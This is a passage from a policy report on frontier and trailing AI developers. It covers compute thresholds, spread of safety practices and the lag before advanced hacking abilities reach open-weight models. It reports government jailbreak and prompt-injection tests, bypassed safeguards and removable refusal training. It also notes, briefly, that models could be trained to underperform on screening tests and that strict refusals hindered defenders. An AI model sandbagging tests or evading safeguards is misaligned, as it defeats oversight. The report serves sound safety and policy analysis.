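Even in its original form, the clause would have missed many followers. It applied only if the teacher model was above 10²⁶ FLOP, which rules out most of the Claude models released in 2026. The bill's main duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. A better clause would depend on the teacher's capability rather than its training compute, though regulators would still have to prove that a follower had used the teacher.

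### Training compute covers less than it used to

When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also improve their models with synthetic data, reinforcement learning and separate models that grade answers. The Commission's guidelines count some of this compute, but not the compute used to train the grading models. They also exclude compute for research that only teaches the developer's staff how to train more efficiently. Most of the leaders' spending on compute goes to experiments, so the total for a finished model leaves out much of the compute used to develop it.

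None of the three thresholds counts the compute that users need to run a model. Extra compute during use can make up for weaker training, because a model can reason for longer or try a task several times. In CAISI's PortBench results, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 percent. If GLM-5.2 had the same chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.583³). The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model however often it tries. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can tell which one worked, which is often possible with software, including attacks on software.

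A follower's model below every threshold could therefore, with repeated attempts, do some things that only a larger model could do in one attempt. The user, rather than the developer, pays for the extra compute, and a criminal group might do so for a valuable target. Regulators can't measure this compute before release, but they could test the model with a generous budget for repeated attempts to get a better idea of what a determined user could do with it.

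### Other ways to decide who is covered

Lawmakers could keep compute but move the threshold, or they could use something else. The table compares the main options.

| Trigger | Effect on followers | Cost to small developers | Foreign open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that rises with the frontier | Leaves out most of them | Very low | Leaves out efficient ones |
| Threshold that falls as efficiency improves | Keeps covering them | Rises until nearly everyone is covered | Covers them if compute estimates are right |
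| Company size | Covers large companies such as Amazon and Alibaba | None | Leaves out strong models from small companies |
| Tested capability | Covers any that reach the chosen level | A screening test | Governments can test the weights themselves |
| Cap on research compute | Covers large domestic followers | None if small users of compute are exempt | No direct effect |

**Moving thresholds.** Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, such as a tenth of its compute. They forecast that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, which would miss many of the leaders' own models and most of the followers'.

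A threshold meant to keep covering one dangerous capability would have to fall instead. Starting at 10²⁶ and falling sixfold a year, it would drop below 10²³ in less than four years. The Commission regards 10²³ as roughly the point at which a model becomes general-purpose, so the threshold would by then cover almost every language model on the market. A single threshold can't both follow the frontier and keep covering capabilities that take less compute to reach each year. The EU allows the Commission to change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but both still have to decide which purpose matters more.

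**Company size.** Revenue is easy to check and doesn't change when algorithms improve. It works fairly well for followers such as Amazon and Meta, which are wealthy and subject to American law. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Z.ai was a small company when it released GLM-5.2, probably the strongest downloadable model at the time. A test based on size alone would also cover large companies that do no AI research, so SB 53 sensibly combines size with compute.

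**Tested capability** is the most direct measure of what regulators care about. It also suits open-weight models better than compute does, because a government can download the weights and test them without the developer's help, as CAISI already does. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. A cheap screening test could reduce the burden on small developers, but developers could train a model to do badly on a known test, and a model might score poorly only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

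OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that is available earlier. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so these limits would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The limits would probably work especially badly for followers, because distillation can greatly improve a model's skills after ordinary pretraining.

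Governments would still need a way to impose duties on foreign developers. The European rules apply if a company puts a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download there. If the developer clearly excludes Europe, a company that builds the model into a European product takes over the provider's duties. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible for commercial use, but it doesn't cover people who download the weights privately.

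Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models when their capabilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. Unlike the other triggers, a cap on research compute covers experiments as well as the final training run, so a company can't avoid it by training one model very efficiently. Because the cap applies to a whole company, it is better suited to slowing the leaders than to checking whether a particular follower's model is safe.

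A cap needs a definition of research, and companies would have a reason to relabel their work to avoid it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would ignore activities that take little compute, which keeps the burden on small developers low, but some useful research takes very little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up Transformers, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/16,000 of the European threshold. About half of the innovations it examined could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

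Training methods that need less compute also make any international limit on compute harder to enforce. backslashN fears that Anthropic's disclosure undermines plans such as Plan A, which would publish AI research and rely on monitoring large groups of chips to stop anyone from misusing it. Nesov replies that whether it does depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods.

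Inspectors could work out how many chips they would have to find from the Commission's other formula for estimating compute. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they run and the share of their capacity in use. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 50 percent of capacity. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 4,300 chips after one year and 720 after two. A secret project with 720 chips would be far harder to detect, so a treaty that relied on counting chips would have to either lower its limit over time or slow the spread of better algorithms.

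## How safety practices spread from leaders to followers

Many followers fall below compute thresholds, so much of what followers do about safety depends on whether they choose to copy the leaders. Amodei argues that a careful leader can make other companies want to copy it.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls this process a race to the top. A careful company publishes its safety techniques for others to use, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to match it. His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

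Amodei admits to a tension in this strategy. A company has more influence over others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that doesn't lead, but less powerfully.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. He doesn't think the second justifies the first, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low and because a company in second place can also race to the top. He likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

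Even if Amodei is right about recruitment, the effect should be strongest among companies that compete for the same people. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic for staff, but DeepSeek and Z.ai hire mainly in China, so they probably lose few candidates to Anthropic.

Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

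### What a follower pays and gains

The easiest way to adopt a safety practice is to use a published method. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American follower Reflection AI trained its first open-weight model, Beam, with deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI published in 2024. A model reads a written safety policy and drafts reasoning and answers to difficult requests. A second model rewrites the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. The model in training then learns from these examples without seeing the policy, so it has to reason about safety by itself.

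Reflection trained one copy of its Beam model for safety and another for skills such as coding, then combined the two. Safety examples made up only 1.6 percent of the safety copy's supervised training data, and safety tasks made up 5 percent of its reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms but cut help with harmless ones by 10.5 percent. Combining the copies recovered most of the lost helpfulness. On Reflection's own tests, the finished model refused or deflected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

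Methods also spread when staff change companies. Reflection's founders, for example, had worked at Google DeepMind. A follower that hires an experienced safety researcher gets knowledge that papers leave out, but has to compete with the leaders' salaries. A follower without such staff may leave published methods unused. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, now SpaceXAI.

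Customers sometimes reward a follower for having weaker safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models had refused to help. But customers also want AI agents that ignore malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2 and used the best one for each situation, but none succeeded. Against attacks that a program kept refining, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Followers therefore have a commercial reason to protect their customers, but less reason to stop those customers from harming other people.

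Outside evaluation is cheap for a follower with open weights, because evaluators can download the model and test it at their own expense. Reflection also had two security firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, test Beam before release. Good results can reassure cautious customers, but a follower can ignore bad results unless a law or a large buyer requires a certain standard.

### Promises and legal deadlines

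Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

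All three leaders had published frameworks by then, as had Amazon, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed the commitments. Signatories that publish nothing face no penalty beyond criticism. A company can write a framework with a few people in a few months, but following it means testing every major model and sometimes delaying a release.

Laws give companies a stronger reason to adopt safety practices. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A follower that pays the cost of complying keeps its access to large markets.

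Mistral's safety practices are harder to judge. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted reports that Mistral had committed to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. A year later, the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The code lets companies give their frameworks to regulators without publishing them in full, so Mistral may have one that the institute's graders couldn't see. The grading also took place before the European Commission could enforce the duties the code covers.

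### How graders compare followers with leaders

For the index, experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C+ |
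| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

The three leaders average 2.32 and the other six companies 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the top three and the rest. By July, the followers weren't catching up. Meta's grade had risen, but Alibaba's was unchanged and those of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

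Followers closer to the frontier don't reliably get better grades. Meta is close to the leaders and has the best grade among the followers, but SpaceXAI has also been close and failed. Country doesn't explain the grades well either, because the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

The index relies mostly on public information, so a company that does good safety work but says little about it can get a poor grade. Meta and Z.ai were the only followers to answer the institute's survey. The institute gave the experts an account of China's regulations to help them judge Chinese companies fairly. The institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and one of the 37 indicators was whether a company had endorsed a call for this. That indicator alone can't explain a gap this large. The index left out Moonshot, MiniMax and Amazon.

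### What tests of the models found

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies disclose. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in three main ways:

- It made 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
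- It gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve attacking part of the Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 never refused.
- It asked sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models did.

GLM-5.2 seems to refuse hacking requests that sound malicious but to help with similar work when the user states no harmful purpose. This may explain why it did worse in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' safety practices. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can help or harm). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Such strict refusals protect well against misuse but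 can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2, but its safeguards were no more effective. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

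CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers apply. This fairly compares what someone who wants to misuse the models would face, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters. But it doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own online service. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked across many kinds of requests. SpaceXAI and Google can fix those models for every user, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

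CAISI concentrates on Chinese followers partly because the Trump administration directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate China's frontier models, as its parent agency, NIST, explains. CAISI's results therefore can't show whether Amazon's or Mistral's models would do better.

### Chinese rules and company practice

Chinese AI companies operate under binding rules, but these mostly deal with problems other than the risks of advanced models. Özcan and colleagues say China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, thinks China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to regulation rather than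 to the companies' leadership on safety.

Chinese organisations have also issued guidance on severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published the second version of their risk management framework in July 2026. It defines unacceptable outcomes and early warning signs in areas such as hacking, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control. In September, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, urged developers and open-source communities to disclose risks and specify prohibited uses.

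Z.ai has recently changed its safety practices. For GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, and published no safety framework. For GLM-5.3 in August, it published hacking results and delayed the release of the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

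Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, which gave defenders some time before anyone could download it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking.

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sorts advanced open-weight models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should withhold red ones. They have to judge each model by what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards. The recommendations are for developers in general, and the framework includes no promises about Z.ai's next model. It leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues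 found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse.

### Which practices survive the release of weights

A follower that releases its weights gives up many but not all of a leader's usual safeguards. The table draws on Tse and colleagues' account.

| Practice | What happens after release |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of training data | It resists later tampering well, but users can supply the missing information |
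| Testing before release | The results stay useful if testers also tried to remove the safeguards |
| Publishing test results and documentation | Outsiders can keep using and checking them |
| Training a model to refuse | Users can undo it with a little further training |
| Filtering prompts and answers | Anyone who runs the weights can switch the filters off |
| Monitoring use and banning accounts | The developer loses this power, though hosting companies keep some of it |

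Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is promising because later training can't simply reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Other methods try to make a trained model forget this knowledge, but researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering need not take much computing power. Suppose a developer uses a classifier with 1 billion parameters to check every token of the training data. By the operation counts given earlier (two per parameter to read a token, six to train on it), the check costs

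(2 × 1) / (6 × P)

of the compute for pretraining, where P is the number of parameters, in billions, that the main model uses for each token. For Beam, P is 23.4, so the check would add about 1.4 percent. The harder problem is deciding what to remove. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but a follower may worry about losing legitimate skills in biology or computer security.

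Reflection has not yet fully adopted this practice. It removed sexual and other unsuitable material, personal data and duplicates from Beam's training data, but put off filtering for particular harms until future models. Its refusal training is easier to demonstrate to customers than data filtering, but much easier to remove.

To test an open-weight model properly, a developer has to try to make it dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other models. Tse and colleagues now consider such tests necessary for advanced open-weight models. A follower needs specialists and extra training runs for these tests, and may learn that it shouldn't release a model it has already paid for.

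Followers can reduce this burden by arguing that a release adds little to the danger from models that people can already download. Reflection rated Beam's risks as limited partly by comparing it with similar open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. Such comparisons may be reasonable for a single release, but each release makes the next one look less dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative risk periodically.

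### Whether safety lags further than capability

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag in safety practice is often longer, though it varies widely.

| Practice | Early example from a leader | Example from a follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Z.ai, with Concordia AI, November 2026 | 38 months |
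| Training an open-weight model for misuse to test it | OpenAI, August 2025 | Z.ai, as a recommendation only, November 2026 | 15 months |
| Limiting early access because of hacking skills | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months |

These lags probably understate the difference, because the table includes only practices that a follower has adopted or at least recommended. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral still had not published a framework in July 2026, almost three years after Anthropic's first. But the shortest lag in the table shows that a follower can react quickly when a danger is obvious. Z.ai may have been responding to both the criticism of GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's example, but it has not shown which mattered more.

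A follower with a weaker model might need fewer precautions, so it is fairer to compare models of equal ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had had a safety framework for about two years when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, while Z.ai had none when it released GLM-5.2 six months later. At least in this case, the follower was further behind in safety practice than in capabilities.

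The likely reason is that followers earn more by closing the gap in capability. Better coding ability attracts customers immediately, whereas stronger biology safeguards mostly protect people who will never buy the model. Followers that release their weights also need different safeguards than leaders do, so they can't copy all of the leaders' practices even when they want to.

### Practices that spread upward

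OpenAI published detailed accounts of its early models before it became more secretive, and followers such as DeepSeek kept up the practice of publishing methods openly. DeepSeek also put its R1 model through peer review at the journal *Nature*, and Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of good practice.

Safety classifiers, small models that check requests and answers for harmful content, are a clearer case of upward spread. Leaders already used such classifiers on their own services, but Meta released the weights of one, Llama Guard, in 2023, and OpenAI released open-weight safety classifiers in 2025. Mistral has since released its own, Shieldstral. A company that adopts one of these classifiers avoids the cost of training its own, and the classifier's developer gains influence over how others define harmful content.

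Leaders also learn from safety research on followers' models. Some studies of how models work internally require access to the weights, which leaders seldom give to outsiders. The distillation experiments described earlier, for example, used open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Refusals may weaken in the same way when a leader lets customers fine-tune a closed model.

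## How long defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads

A leader that restricts a dangerous capability can also give defenders early access, so that they can prepare before a follower releases an equally capable model. Suppose a leader's new model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The leader withholds it from the public but lets software companies use it to find and fix as many flaws in their software as they can. Once a follower releases a model that is just as good, attackers can use it to look for the remaining flaws.

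If the follower reaches the capability *L* months after the leader, and the leader takes *a* months to give defenders access, the defenders have *L* − *a* months to prepare. AISI calls this preparation time. It ends when any developer first releases a model with the capability but without strong safeguards. If a follower releases the model's weights, preparation time ends permanently, because nobody can recall them.

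### Measured lags in hacking

Hacking ability is fairly easy to measure, since an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like the best models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

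AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. The one it describes in detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

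AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few. It also can't tell from them whether a model stalled because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of long tasks. That distinction matters little to an attacker, and real break-ins resemble these long attacks more than short exercises. But the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

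The 4-to-7-month range applies to the best follower. On the 32-step attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time.

Epoch AI published a slightly longer estimate in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking version of Epoch's index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so Epoch put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

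The two estimates differ mainly in when the counting stops. AISI counted from the leader's release to the follower's, whereas Epoch counted from the leader's release to October, two months after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. From release to release, GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind. If AISI had counted to the month it published, its range would have been roughly five to eight months. AISI's method measures how much time defenders had before a capability spread, and Epoch's measures how old the best freely available capability is today.

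The estimates also cover different models and tests. Some scores on Epoch's index come from only a few benchmarks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and a trailing developer that concentrates on one dangerous skill may come closer to the frontier in that skill than in general ability.

Other measurements gave similar results. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, according to NIST. The Decoder reported that a Lyptus Research study found open models to be about 5.7 months behind.

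All these comparisons give the models equal or similar budgets, but attackers can spend more. Lyptus measured the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks a model can complete. For GPT-5.3-Codex it rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the budget went from two million tokens to ten million. Lyptus also found that this length doubles every 5.7 months as models improve, so the larger budget was worth

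5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. If followers' models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker willing to pay for them could do some things well before the measured lag suggests. The cost is not much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

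### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

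Some defenders used the time well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Checking flaws, reporting them and writing fixes now took longer than finding them, and an unknown number of those found remained unfixed. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced tools, so the first 200 partners were a very small share, though many of them maintain software that others rely on.

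Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but that did not stop another developer from releasing a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The launch led to no catastrophe, but OpenAI kept the model's weights and could refuse requests or ban users, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without such controls. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics took the lack of a catastrophe as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, in June.

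Open-weight models took longer to catch up. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW, a company that automates security testing, said GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came somewhat closer to Mythos in July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to release the weights two weeks later.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (September 29, 2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. But Lambert, who often defends open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly lower than Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165.

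If GLM-5.3 counts as an equal, L was about six months, measured from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview in February. The announcement came six weeks later, so most defenders had a little under five months. If the five-point gap matters, defenders still had time in October to prepare for the most difficult attacks. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and one follower came close in less than three.

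GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on the Claude models they tested. Skilled attackers could remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, so weak safeguards mainly help people who lack the skill or hardware to do that.

Trailing developers had probably not matched the leaders' newest hacking abilities by late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier in general ability in November, but general scores predict hacking skill poorly.

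### From a published fix to a protected computer

A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Defenders therefore gain more from installing fixes before this capability spreads than from installing the same fixes later, when attackers can use a model to study each one as it appears.

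Even a hint that a flaw exists may be enough for others to find it. In October 2026, researchers found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and maintainers planned to distribute the fix before announcing it. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the engineer Dan Lorenc, whose team heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently that night. The secrecy around the fix ended more than six hours early.

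A simple calculation shows how the value of the lag depends on the speed of repair. Suppose owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every H months. If the defenders have T months, the share still exposed when the capability spreads is

2^(−T/H).

The table gives this share for some illustrative values.

| Time to fix half (H) | T = 5 months | T = 7 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
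| 1 month | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 months | 50% | 38% | 19% |
| 24 months | 87% | 82% | 71% |

A browser that updates itself belongs near the top of the table, and old equipment in hospitals and power stations near the bottom. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic thought securing critical infrastructure might take years, so two extra months do little for such systems. Halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the preparation time, and defenders have more control over how quickly they make repairs than over how soon trailing developers catch up.

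### What happened after the capability spread

Some experts called October 2026 "Black October" because it brought so many serious flaws and break-ins. In *AISN #84*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the surge to AI that finds flaws and helps hackers exploit them. The surge came less than two months after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that the release caused it. Researchers found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leader's model. Leaders' public models are evidently enough to produce a surge of discoveries, some of them by people who want to fix the flaws.

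In October 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. By October 30, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of much change. That day, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes that software companies now have to make.

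Lambert's comparison probably understates the danger of a leak in April. GLM-5.3 reached attackers after defenders had spent months using the leaders' models to fix flaws, while a leak would have let both sides start at the same time. A month is also a short time to judge by, because attackers need time to turn a flaw into a useful attack and victims may not notice a break-in right away. Still, the evidence counts against predictions of immediate disaster, such as one Lambert cites from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

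### Why the same plan works less well in biology

Giving defenders early access to a model is unusually well suited to protecting against hacking. Just Security points out that defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in, but that other dangers may need a different response. For example, a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would not give defenders a comparable list of flaws to fix.

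Developing a vaccine takes longer than trailing AI developers take to catch up in hacking. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first regulator approved a vaccine after full trials nearly eleven months later, in December. That was extraordinarily fast, and producing and distributing billions of doses took much longer. Vaccine developers also couldn't start until they knew which virus they faced. Governments can prepare for unknown pathogens by stockpiling masks or improving ventilation, but that takes factories and building work, whereas a software company can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost.

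Attackers face physical obstacles too. They need materials and laboratory skill, so a biological attack might come long after the release of a model that could help with it. AISI also warns that its results apply only to hacking, so the lag in biology may be different. But if the two lags are similar, a follower could release a model with this capability before defenders had a vaccine or an adequate stockpile.

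### Adapting to spread or preventing it

People who favour adaptation expect dangerous capabilities to spread and want society to use the time before then to prepare. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets their call as an admission that governments can no longer restrict such capabilities to benign users.

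Defenders can adapt only if the lag before a capability spreads is longer than the time it takes to share access, find the worst flaws and install the fixes. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser or a large cloud service, but not for a hospital with old equipment. Defenders also have to prepare repeatedly. By the time GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview, the leaders had moved further ahead, and defenders had to prepare for new attacks before they had finished preparing for the old ones.

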